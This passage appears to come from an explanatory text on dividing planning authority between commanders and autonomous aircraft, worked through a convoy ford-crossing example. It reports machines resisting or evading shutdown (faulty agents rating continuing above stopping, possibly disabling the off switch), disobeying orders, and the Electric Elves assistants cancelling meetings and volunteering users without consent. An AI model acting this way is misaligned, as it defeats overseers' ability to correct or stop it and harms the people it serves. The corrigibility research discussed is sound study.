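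The camera is a bigger worry because it may not show the depth in muddy water, much as the infrared sensor in DASH 2 could not see through cloud. The software might then report the ford as passable without real evidence, and the plan would appear to satisfy the crossing constraint without actually doing so. If the survey gives no real information, the plan is worth 60, the same as sending the trucks across without a survey. That is still higher than Plan B, so the score alone would not rule the plan out. The commander has to say what counts as confirmation, such as a measured depth or a person wading across ahead of the first truck.

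The drive to the ford takes 45 minutes, the crossing 15 and the last stretch another 45, so trucks that leave at 16:05 arrive at 17:50. The aircraft needs 12 minutes to reach the ford and 10 to survey it, so the result comes at 16:22. If the commander waits for it before moving the trucks, they arrive at 18:07, after dark. They must leave by 16:15, so the commander has to send them south at least seven minutes before anyone knows whether they can cross.

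## Dividing planning authority between people and machines

The plan to survey the ford while the trucks drive south involves many smaller decisions, such as the aircraft's path around the camp, its height and when it should abandon the survey and return. A commander who approved each of these would have little attention left for the convoy, but leaving them all to the planner would let software send loaded ambulances towards a river. Planning authority is the right to choose, change or approve a plan or a stated part of one, and several schemes exist for splitting it.

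### Levels of automation

Most of these schemes build on a scale of ten levels from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remote control for undersea vehicles. Later researchers usually give the scale in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
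| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception. They differ in what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond. Suppose the planner proposes routing an aircraft east of the camp instead of west. Under consent, the aircraft waits until the supervisor agrees. Under exception, it turns east after a set time, such as 30 seconds, unless the supervisor objects.

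Requiring consent wastes time whenever the supervisor is busy, while management by exception lets the machine act on some decisions the supervisor hasn't seen. A supervisor who reads nine out of ten notices before the time runs out has only a 12% chance of reading all of the next 20 in time. That may be acceptable for a choice between two harmless paths, but not for a flight over the camp.

A mission rarely fits a single level of automation. The aircraft might take photographs without help, the software might estimate the river's depth from them, and a person might still decide whether the trucks go in. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave a separate level to each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing what to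 automate and how far. They also pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a supervisor who no longer flies the aircraft has to monitor it, which is not always easier.

Critics commonly object that the scale has only one dimension, so more automation always means less human control. It cannot represent an aircraft that flies itself but turns back as soon as the supervisor presses a button, which has high levels of both automation and human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

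Critics also doubt that such models predict how people behave at work. In a reply to fellow human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems, in which case their predictions fail to match what researchers observe in real settings. Jamieson and Skraaning want the field to move away from constrained, artificial experiments and towards the problems that designers of real systems face.

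Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, keep the idea of a level but tie it to tasks. A mission breaks down into tasks and subtasks, and for each one a designer can state who does it and who must authorise it. A "level" for the whole machine is then only a rough summary of these assignments. This answers the complaint about a single dimension, but not the complaint about prediction, which only tests in realistic conditions can answer. It also suggests that a commander should ignore any claim that a machine "operates at level 6" until someone explains which decisions that covers.

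### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman based their own scheme on team sports. A team captain calls a play that everyone has practised, and the players fill in the details, so the captain doesn't have to direct every movement. In the same way, a supervisor can call a named play, and the planner works out how the machines will carry it out.

For this to work, the supervisor and the planner need a shared model of the task, arranged as a hierarchy. A play called "survey a crossing" might include choosing an aircraft, getting it there, taking measurements and sending back the result, each of which contains smaller steps. The supervisor can enter the hierarchy at any point and specify as much or as little as they like.

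The supervisor decides how much of the plan to specify, and the planner completes the rest. A supervisor in a hurry might say only "survey a crossing, south ford." With more time or more concerns, the supervisor might add that the second aircraft should go, that it should pass west of the camp and out of earshot, and that the result must arrive before the trucks do. If no plan satisfies all the conditions, the planner should report this and let the supervisor choose which one to relax.

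QinetiQ, a British defence research company, has worked on a related idea in which an operator can set goals for several uncrewed aircraft at different levels of abstraction. For the convoy, the most abstract goal would be to find a way across the river by daylight. A more specific goal would be to survey the ford, and the most specific would be a path for one aircraft. An abstract goal takes less time to give, but the planner has to infer more, so an error in its estimate of the intent can do more harm.

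The usefulness of a play depends on how well it was prepared. If nobody wrote one for surveying a ford, the supervisor has to build the task from smaller parts when there is least time. A supervisor can also be tempted to use the closest available play. A "survey a bridge" play used at the ford would photograph the water's surface without measuring its depth.

### What experiments have found

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tested plays with six pairs of people. Each pair shared a pool of simulated aircraft and searched two neighbouring areas. Their tasks, in order of priority, were to deal with high-value targets, identify and track military vehicles, mark civilian vehicles and answer chat messages. In the first condition, they controlled everything by hand. In the second, they had tools for managing the cameras, such as one that coupled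 two aircraft so that their cameras pointed at the same spot. In the third, they could call plays that controlled both the flying and the camera.

Plays gave higher accuracy and the highest overall score, which weighted each task by its priority. The 12 participants were young men who played video games for an average of 14 hours a week and had no military or flying experience, so the result may not apply to tired staff officers. But Fern and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which plays improved performance and workload compared with manual control or automation that handled one aircraft at a time.

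Studies disagree on whether operators do better under consent or exception. In a simulated search for targets, Ruff and colleagues found that operators did better under consent than under manual control or exception. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) found that exception did best on several measures. In that simulation, one person supervised four highly automated aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. The researchers compared four levels of decision support, with either few or many changes of plan.

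However, the aircraft destroyed more friendly targets by mistake under exception. An average score can therefore improve while the worst outcome becomes more common. A commander choosing between consent and exception needs to know both the average score and how often the worst outcome occurs, and the latter matters far more when an action is irreversible.

The worst level in that experiment showed operators when they were likely to be overloaded and suggested ways to relieve the pressure. Operators became overwhelmed because they tried to perfect the schedule for all four aircraft at once instead of dealing with what was about to happen. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* reports a similar problem with frequent replanning, which raised workload and lowered performance. Results were poor when operators and the software differed on when to consider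 a new plan. A planner that prompts operators for approval too often can perform worse than one that prompts them less and misses a few small improvements.

These costs limit how many machines one person can supervise. A simple estimate is

number of vehicles = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go unattended before its performance drops, and interaction time (IT) is how long each interaction takes. If an aircraft can fly alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can handle 10 / 2 + 1 = 6 aircraft. But vehicles also wait when the supervisor is busy with another one, is working out what is going on, or hasn't noticed a problem. If this adds two minutes to each interaction, the estimate falls to 10 / 4 + 1 = 3.5, or three aircraft in practice.

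*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* used simulation for a fuller calculation. Including waiting times cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by up to 67%, and most of the delay arose because operators had lost track of the situation. Management by exception should remove much of the waiting, since the aircraft don't need an operator's answer before acting. But the loss of awareness alone cut capacity by 36%. Mitchell and colleagues also found that delays from lost awareness made up most of the waiting, and concluded that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, with a clear upper limit.

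Lowering the level of automation doesn't avoid the problem. Cummings and Mitchell warn that operators may lose skills and awareness if the level is too high, while if it is too low, routine tasks may overload their memory and a failure may cause chaos. By these estimates, one supervisor can comfortably handle two aircraft, provided they aren't also assigned several other missions.

### Authority granted in advance

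Consent and exception both need a person who can answer at the time. If the link may fail, or events will move too fast for a person to answer, the commander can decide beforehand. Devitt (2023), in a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes doing this with advance control directives. These are modeled on advance care directives in medicine, in which patients record the treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide.

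A commander would prepare a directive over many simulation sessions with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow down events too fast for a person to follow and speed up those too slow to hold attention. The commander would approve a set of decision paths for each scenario. The machine would later compare its sensor data with those scenarios, act only as the directive allows, and provide a record when communications return.

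The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, and the terrain, weather and types of mission the directive covers. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which behaviour. One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a set of rules for robots sent into tunnels to find trapped miners.

Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every case. Devitt responds that designers can limit a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that a machine won't depart from the agreement. This makes the machine more predictable, but it doesn't help if the river has changed since the commander approved the plan.

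The commander's approval also has to be informed and considered. A patient's directive carries less weight if the patient had poor information or signed after a single conversation. By the same reasoning, Devitt holds that a commander who received only part of the relevant information can't be fully responsible for what they approved. A commander who ticks 40 boxes ten minutes before take-off has given formal approval but made few real decisions.

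The convoy already has a one-line directive, which is the commander's read-back answer about surveying the ford with the link down. A fuller version would specify when this authority starts and stops:

- It widens when the aircraft have confirmed that the bridge is unusable and cannot reach the commander. They may then survey the ford without asking.
- It narrows if the camera fails or fuel runs low, when an aircraft may only fly home.
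- It lapses when the link returns, and at 17:00 in any case, because trucks still waiting at the ford after that cannot reach the hospital by 18:00.

The conditions for widening the machine's authority need the most care. In the fictional evacuation by Hepworth and colleagues, the vehicle relaxes the commander's limit on detours on its own when its message fails to get through. The commander approves the detour when it is already under way, and so is mostly excusing a decision the vehicle has made.

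If losing the link gives the machine more authority, an enemy with a jammer can trigger the change. The commander should therefore extend its authority only to actions that would be acceptable even if an enemy had deliberately triggered them. Surveying a ford passes this test if the aircraft is expendable, but firing a weapon would usually fail it.

### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

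People disagree about whether advance authority is enough. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where people feared that such weapons might roam a large area for long periods with no supervisor. The term still has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews, list four elements that most definitions share: trained operators with good information, the means and time to intervene, predictable and reliable machines, and a system of accountability from design to retirement.

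Hepworth and colleagues object mainly to the second element. A machine that depends on constant oversight needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam. Requiring a person to approve each step also sacrifices the speed that made the machine attractive. They find it paradoxical to field an autonomous system and then restrict its autonomy to satisfy a requirement for control. Armies know who is responsible without supervising their lieutenants in this way.

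They propose "meaningful human command" instead. The commander states the intent, sets limits, and lets a tested and certified machine decide how to act within them. They say that a chain of decisions always leads to the machine's use, and that accountability comes from this chain. They also revise the earlier ratings of how far mission command applies to machines. Shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative move from "yes and no" to "yes", two with qualifications, and only mutual trust remains a "no".

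The basis for those upgrades is weak. Hepworth and colleagues draw them largely from a fictional evacuation they wrote, in which the vehicle interprets its orders correctly and the casualty survives. They could just as easily have written a story in which the vehicle got stuck on the detour, and it would have supported the opposite ratings.

Critics start by asking who is responsible when something goes wrong. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross argues for effective supervision of autonomous weapons and the ability to intervene and switch them off in time. It also wants a ban on those that select and attack people. On this view, a commander who can't find out what a machine is doing, or can't stop it, has only nominal responsibility for it.

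*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues from experience. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan that had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

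Ramos believes software might have noticed contradictions in the reports, but should not make such a decision in close combat on the ground. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings, such as the open ocean. Full human control did not prevent a mistake in this episode, even though the person in control was well trained. But that person knew they were making the decision and could answer for it, which is what the critics want to preserve.

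Visser (2026) argues in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* that machines can help a force that has lost contact with headquarters stay within the commander's intent, provided that a person keeps the authority to judge and direct. In one of Visser's scenarios, two fighter pilots lose communications on the way to a strike and decide for themselves whether to continue. They can do this because they are in the aircraft. If an aircraft has no crew, the person with authority over it has to be somewhere else and may be unable to reach it when communications fail.

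Both sides also have to deal with control that exists only in name. Devitt describes people who take the blame for a system's actions even though it left them with little awareness and no real ability to act. A commander who signed a vague directive or a supervisor with five seconds to veto a strike could end up in that position.

### The same mission with the link down

Suppose the link fails at 16:00, just as the aircraft find the bridge destroyed. They can regain the link by flying for eight minutes from either the bridge or the ford. The commander needs two minutes to decide, and the trucks need an hour and 45 minutes to reach the hospital via the ford.

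Under strict control, the aircraft may not start a new task while nobody can intervene, so both fly back for instructions. Under command, they follow the commander's one-line directive. One surveys the ford until 16:22, then flies back to report. The other stays at the bridge because nobody gave it another task.

| Arrangement | Commander hears about the bridge | Trucks leave | Convoy arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
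| Strict control | 16:08 | 16:10 | 17:55 |
| Command, with the one-line directive | 16:30 | 16:32 | 18:17 |
| Command, with the second aircraft sent back at once | 16:08 | 16:10 | 17:55 |

The aircraft with more authority get the convoy there 22 minutes later because they use that authority to gather information that nobody can act on. Sending the second aircraft back with the news fixes this. The improved directive's one advantage over strict control is that the survey finishes at 16:22 instead of 16:28, which hardly matters because the trucks don't reach the ford until 16:55.

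Now suppose that an enemy jams the whole area until evening, and the aircraft can reach only the convoy's leader, by short-range radio. Strict control fails because nobody surveys the ford, and the trucks wait at the roadside past dark. Command also fails. The aircraft can tell the convoy's leader that the ford is passable, but the leader has no authority to go there because the order allows only the commander to redirect the convoy.

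Before the mission, the commander can authorise the leader to drive to the ford if the bridge is down and headquarters doesn't answer by 16:15. The trucks can then arrive by 18:00. This gives the authority to a person at the river, who can hear the survey result and look at the water before the first truck goes in.

Under this arrangement, people are also accountable if a truck is lost. The commander answers for allowing the move and for defining a passable ford, and the leader answers for entering the ford. If the planner had only inferred that the commander would want the trucks to go, the critics would be right that nobody had made the decision.

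Hepworth and colleagues are right that demanding constant intervention can cause a mission to fail, at least when the delegated task is as harmless as a survey flight. The critics' argument is stronger when a mistake could kill someone and no person nearby can stop it. For those decisions, keeping a person in charge may mean accepting the delay while waiting for the communications link.

### An authority table for the convoy

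A commander can settle most of this before take-off by listing the decisions that may come up and dividing the authority for each. In the table, "near the camp" means close enough for people there to hear the engines.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | By when | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route, away from the camp | Planner | Supervisor, by exception | 30 seconds after the notice appears on the supervisor's screen | Fly the new route if the notice appeared, otherwise one approved before take-off |
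| Altitude | Planner | Nobody within the agreed band, supervisor outside it | Before the aircraft leaves the band | Stay in the band |
| Change of target area | Planner | Commander | Two minutes after the report, or at once if the link is down | Survey the ford if the bridge is down and send the other aircraft to report, but go nowhere else |
| Entry near the camp | Planner or supervisor | Commander | Before the aircraft gets within earshot | Stay out |
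| Redirecting the convoy | Planner | Commander | 16:15 | The convoy's leader may drive to the ford and wait there for the survey |
| Abort | Anyone | No approval needed | At once | Planner brings the aircraft home when fuel reaches the reserve |

The table combines the schemes. Routes use management by exception because a poor route wastes only a few minutes. Entry near the camp needs consent because people there may mistake a low-flying aircraft for an attack. The ford is approved in advance, but a third crossing further along the river is not. Two separate questions are when the machine should consult a person even though it has the authority to act, and how an aircraft behaves when it loses its communications link.

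Designers are most likely to leave the column for silence blank, which leaves some decisions that nobody has the authority to make. The original order had this gap because it didn't specify who could redirect the trucks if the commander was out of reach. The commander can find such gaps by removing one person at a time from the table. For example, if the supervisor falls ill, nobody can approve an altitude outside the band. That may be fine for an hour, but not if a storm forces the aircraft to climb.

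Overlapping authority is harder to spot because each row of the table looks complete. The supervisor can reroute an aircraft, and the commander can change its target area. Suppose the commander sends the second aircraft to the ford while the supervisor keeps it near the bridge as a relay. A planner that follows the latest instruction will turn the aircraft around each time one of them corrects the other, and both will think it is malfunctioning. The table needs a rule for these conflicts. For example, a change of target area could override a change of route until the commander releases the aircraft.

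It makes sense to let anyone abort the survey, because a delayed stop is usually worse than an unnecessary one. But only the commander should be able to restart it. Otherwise, a supervisor who stops the aircraft after seeing people on the riverbank may find that a colleague has already sent it out again.

Management by exception typically goes wrong when the planner treats silence as approval. It sends a notice, receives no objection and goes ahead, but the supervisor may never have received the notice. The 30 seconds in the first row therefore begin when the notice appears on the screen, not when the planner sends it. The screen also needs to show what will happen when the time runs out. Otherwise, a supervisor used to giving consent may assume that the aircraft is still waiting for an answer when it has already turned east.

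## Deciding when the machine should act, ask or accept being stopped

Under the convoy's authority table, the planner may change an aircraft's route unless the supervisor objects within 30 seconds. The table doesn't cover whether the planner should ask first. Suppose an aircraft is about to leave for the ford, and the planner finds a longer route that follows the road the trucks will take. The detour would show whether the road is clear, but it would delay the survey of the ford. Whether it is worth the delay depends on which matters more to the commander, and the order doesn't rank them.

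The planner can fly the detour, drop it, or ask and wait for an answer. A related problem comes up when the supervisor tells an aircraft to stop. If the planner's only aim is the goal it has inferred, carrying on may score higher than obeying.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats helping someone as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. Only the person knows those preferences, so the robot has to infer them from what the person does. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

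An assistance game differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the robot's aim is always to get the person what they want. A robot that copied a person's reward function might watch them in the morning and learn to seek coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game learns to make coffee for the person. Second, the person has a reason to teach, so they may act slightly inefficiently when doing so gives the robot more information about what they want.

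In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.48 and a staple at 0.52. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.04 at first but gains 3.2 from the robot's work. A commander could similarly choose a compromise between speed and shelter on a practice map, even where the fastest road was slightly better.

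Without such teaching, a robot can learn only so much by watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases in which every action that suits one goal also suits another. Suppose only the ridge road suits a commander in a hurry, while the ridge and valley roads are equally good for a commander saving fuel. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing the commander take the ridge road raises the probability that the commander is in a hurry to only 0.67, even if the commander never makes a mistake.

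### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an assistance game to work out when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It doesn't know U, but it assigns a probability to each possible value. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

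- Acting is worth E[U], the expected utility of the action.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a fully rational person is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average can't be lower than E[U] or 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad.

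Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the commander would want the road checked, which makes the detour worth +10, and a 0.3 probability that the commander would rather have the ford result sooner, which makes it worth −20. Flying the detour without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking first has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the supervisor would veto the detour in the second case. The difference of 6 is the expected loss that the veto prevents.

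Deferring helps only because the person's decision carries information about U. If a random fault stopped the aircraft half the time, regardless of the detour's value, waiting to see whether the fault occurred would yield 0.5, which is less than acting would yield. A robot that is already certain of U gains nothing by asking even a perfect supervisor.

### Mistakes and delays

Real supervisors make mistakes, especially when they are tired or busy. If the supervisor errs with probability *e*, whether the detour is good or bad, asking is worth

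0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

The value of asking falls below 1, the value of acting, once *e* exceeds 6/13, or about 0.46. The supervisor can be wrong almost half the time and still be worth asking, but only because the planner is so unsure. If the planner gave the detour a 0.95 chance of being good, acting would be worth 8.5 and asking 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so a supervisor who erred one time in ten would not be worth asking. If the 0.95 is too high, perhaps because the planner has a poor model of the commander, the planner stops asking when asking is most needed.

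*The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For adults, the paper assumes that people err less when more is at stake, as in the noisy-choice model. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the advantage of deferring over the better of acting and switching off is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

μ is the average of U, and σ² is its variance, which measures the robot's uncertainty. E[π′] is how much more readily the person allows an action as its value rises, so it measures how well their decisions track U. P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if those corrections came at random, and the first is what it gains because they don't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution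 and the noisy-choice model as unrealistic. It shows that for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating that uncertainty made the robot defer more but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

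The calculation so far treats the supervisor's time, and the aircraft's, as free. A delay that costs *c* lowers the value of asking to 7 − 13e − c:

| Supervisor's error rate | Value of asking, before any delay | Highest delay cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

If each minute of circling lowers the plan's value by 0.5, the planner should wait up to nine minutes for a supervisor who is wrong one time in ten, but less than two minutes for one who is wrong four times in ten.

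Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that asking about smaller steps reduces errors but adds delay. People judge long plans badly, but a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless. They also found a problem that appears only when the game has more than one round. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and proposes an action worth −1, and the person tells it to shut down. Another action might be worth +1, so the robot could score higher by staying on and proposing that one next. They propose giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the robot off. The robot can then take a shutdown order to mean that no other action is worth trying either. The convoy's supervisor likewise needs a way to reject the detour without grounding the aircraft.

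*The Oversight Game* (2025) starts from the limits of human attention and studies when best to apply oversight, without trying to learn what the person wants. This avoids errors in inferring the goal, but the convoy's planner would still need the goal to decide where to fly.

### The Electric Elves

The off-switch game assumes that the person always answers. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe an office where people often didn't. Their research group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves for more than six months. Each member had a software assistant, named Friday, that could reach them by handheld computer, mobile phone or workstation. Its most frequent and difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user generally knew best, but questions were a nuisance, and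 colleagues might be kept waiting at the meeting until the user replied.

At first, Friday learned from users' earlier answers which decisions to make itself and which to hand over. Once it had handed a decision over, it waited indefinitely. The researchers then added a fixed rule that Friday would decide for itself after five minutes without a reply. Performance improved, but when the system ran around the clock there were some dramatic failures:

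- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe did not want to give, also after a time-out.

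The fixed rule ignored how much a wrong decision would cost and whether Friday knew enough to make it. The researchers replaced it with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps planned in advance. Some steps hand the decision to a person or to the software, usually for a limited time. Others change the arrangements to buy time, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. To compare strategies, they calculated an expected value for each. For "ask the user, and decide yourself if there is no answer by time T", it is

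EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_software(T) − W(T)] ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

P(t) is how likely a reply is at time *t*, Q is the expected quality of a decision by the user or the software, and W is the harm from keeping everyone waiting. The first integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the second gives the chance that none does.

The planner can compare strategies for the detour in the same way. Suppose the supervisor errs one time in ten and has a 0.6 chance of answering within two minutes. Circling for those two minutes carries a penalty of 1. The planner can then gain two more minutes by rescheduling the other aircraft, which carries a penalty of 2, and the chance of an answer is again 0.6.

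| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Fly the detour without asking | 1.00 |
| Ask, then drop the detour if nobody answers | 2.42 |
| Ask, then fly it if nobody answers | 2.82 |
| Ask, buy time, ask again, then drop it | 2.99 |
| Ask, buy time, ask again, then fly it | 3.15 |

Asking twice is best, and what the planner does after a second silence hardly affects the score. Dropping the detour lowers the score by 0.16 points but removes a 5% chance that the aircraft flies a harmful detour nobody approved. A commander would probably accept that trade. The figures also hold only if a second request is as likely to get through as the first. If the supervisor is silent because the link is down, the extra two minutes are wasted, so the planner should check the link before delaying to ask again.

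The Electric Elves software chose strategies by modelling the situation as a Markov decision process. It made many thousands of decisions about when to hand over control, and Scerri and colleagues report that these were consistently sensible. They were judging their own system, though, and it mostly managed their own meetings, where a mistake did far less harm than one would at a river crossing. In separate experiments, the software acted alone more often when changing the arrangements carried a very low or very high penalty, and less often in between, so designers can't assume that a lower penalty for delay always makes the software consult people more.

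Users also wanted certain decisions always to come to them, whatever the calculation favoured, so the researchers added constraints that let a user forbid or require an action. The convoy's authority table includes such a constraint, which requires consent for flights near the camp.

### When obeying costs something

An order is also a kind of veto, because it rules out what the machine would otherwise have done. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that if people sometimes give poor orders, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on them can do better than one that always obeys. Always obeying is best only if the person never errs. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot's advantage over an obedient one grew as it learned, and it eventually followed an order only when the order was the best choice.

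That result assumes that the robot's model contains everything the person cares about. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models were missing some features. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed orders. Irrelevant extra features did little harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually outperformed a robot that always obeyed. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few. If the planner's model leaves out how frightening a low aircraft is, the commander's order to fly the long way around the camp looks like a mistake, and the planner may plan a shorter route instead.

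Milli and colleagues suggest a test for features missing from a robot's model of human preferences. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each would be the best choice under some set of preferences its model can represent. If too many orders fail this test, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but err on the side of obedience until then.

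### What the person cannot see

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that even when the robot has exactly the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational, the robot sometimes does best by not consulting them.

In their main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

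| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can judge only by the version. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the person agrees. Always asking therefore averages 1 over all cases. The assistant does better if it asks only about new code, which can crash the computer, and runs old code at once, since the worst result is a harmless failure. That policy averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

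Garber and colleagues prove that the obvious remedies can backfire. Giving the person more information, or giving the machine less, sometimes makes the machine defer less often under the best policy. Adding a limited channel of communication can do the same. But if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision.

In the convoy example, the aircraft can see the river, and the commander knows how heavily loaded the ambulances are. If a message reads only "Approve crossing?", the commander has to guess the river's depth and current. Adding the measured depth, the speed of the current and a photograph comes closer to what the proof requires, but the message then takes longer to read, and the proof doesn't account for the demand on the commander's attention.

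### Errors in the machine's own goal

The argument for deferring also depends on the machine calculating correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a machine with a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign, so that it counts a large loss as a large gain. In half of those cases, it takes an action that leaves the person 50 worse off. That 5% chance lowers the expected result by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in the game. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine rates continuing above stopping. It is certain of the sign, so it learns nothing about the error from the person's order.

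If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey the command, the person can get an expected result of 0.9. But the loss returns if the machine can avoid situations where the command works, because the faulty version will avoid them. Carey also shows that the test proposed by Milli and colleagues can miss an error. A machine that treats two different actions as the same will predict the person's choices perfectly and still carry out the wrong action. If shutting down is one of the two actions, the machine may never shut down.

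Freedman and Gleave reply that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. In their variations on the game, the machines that broke the strict rules usually paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the person had rejected. This result is reassuring for situations where supervisors err or take time, but it doesn't address Carey's case, in which a faulty machine goes ahead and causes the loss.

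*The Veto Variable* (2026) collects the conditions for deference. The machine's uncertainty about its goal must be well calibrated, and it must treat the person's interventions as reasonably good evidence about that goal. It must also have no other way to get the same information. Otherwise, as *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges, the machine might do best by disabling the switch, finding out what it needs to know and then deciding for itself. An engineer can't confirm all these conditions for a planner in the field. Carey therefore wants the stop to depend on a small, separate module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong.

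### Making a machine indifferent to interruption

A module of that kind is only reliable if the rest of the machine doesn't work against it. One approach is to make sure the machine gains nothing by working against it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies machines that learn from rewards while people sometimes interrupt them. In one example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted it to change its priorities.

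Their solution is to keep interruptions out of what the robot learns. An interruption temporarily replaces the robot's choice of action, and the robot should learn as if no further interruption will happen. Some learning methods already do this. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value using the best action available next, whatever the robot does next. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot takes, so forced actions distort its estimates unless programmers modify the method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly towards higher reward, with Sarsa.

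The proof requires that the robot can still explore enough between interruptions and assumes that the reward function is correct. It therefore covers an aircraft that learns to avoid a route because supervisors keep stopping it there, but not a planner that works out in advance that a stop would prevent it from reaching its goal.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) address that second case. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with people's attempts to correct it. The system must also not deceive or manipulate people, should repair its safety measures or report when they break, and must make sure that any systems it creates are equally correctable. Soares and colleagues then try to write a utility function for a machine with a shutdown button.

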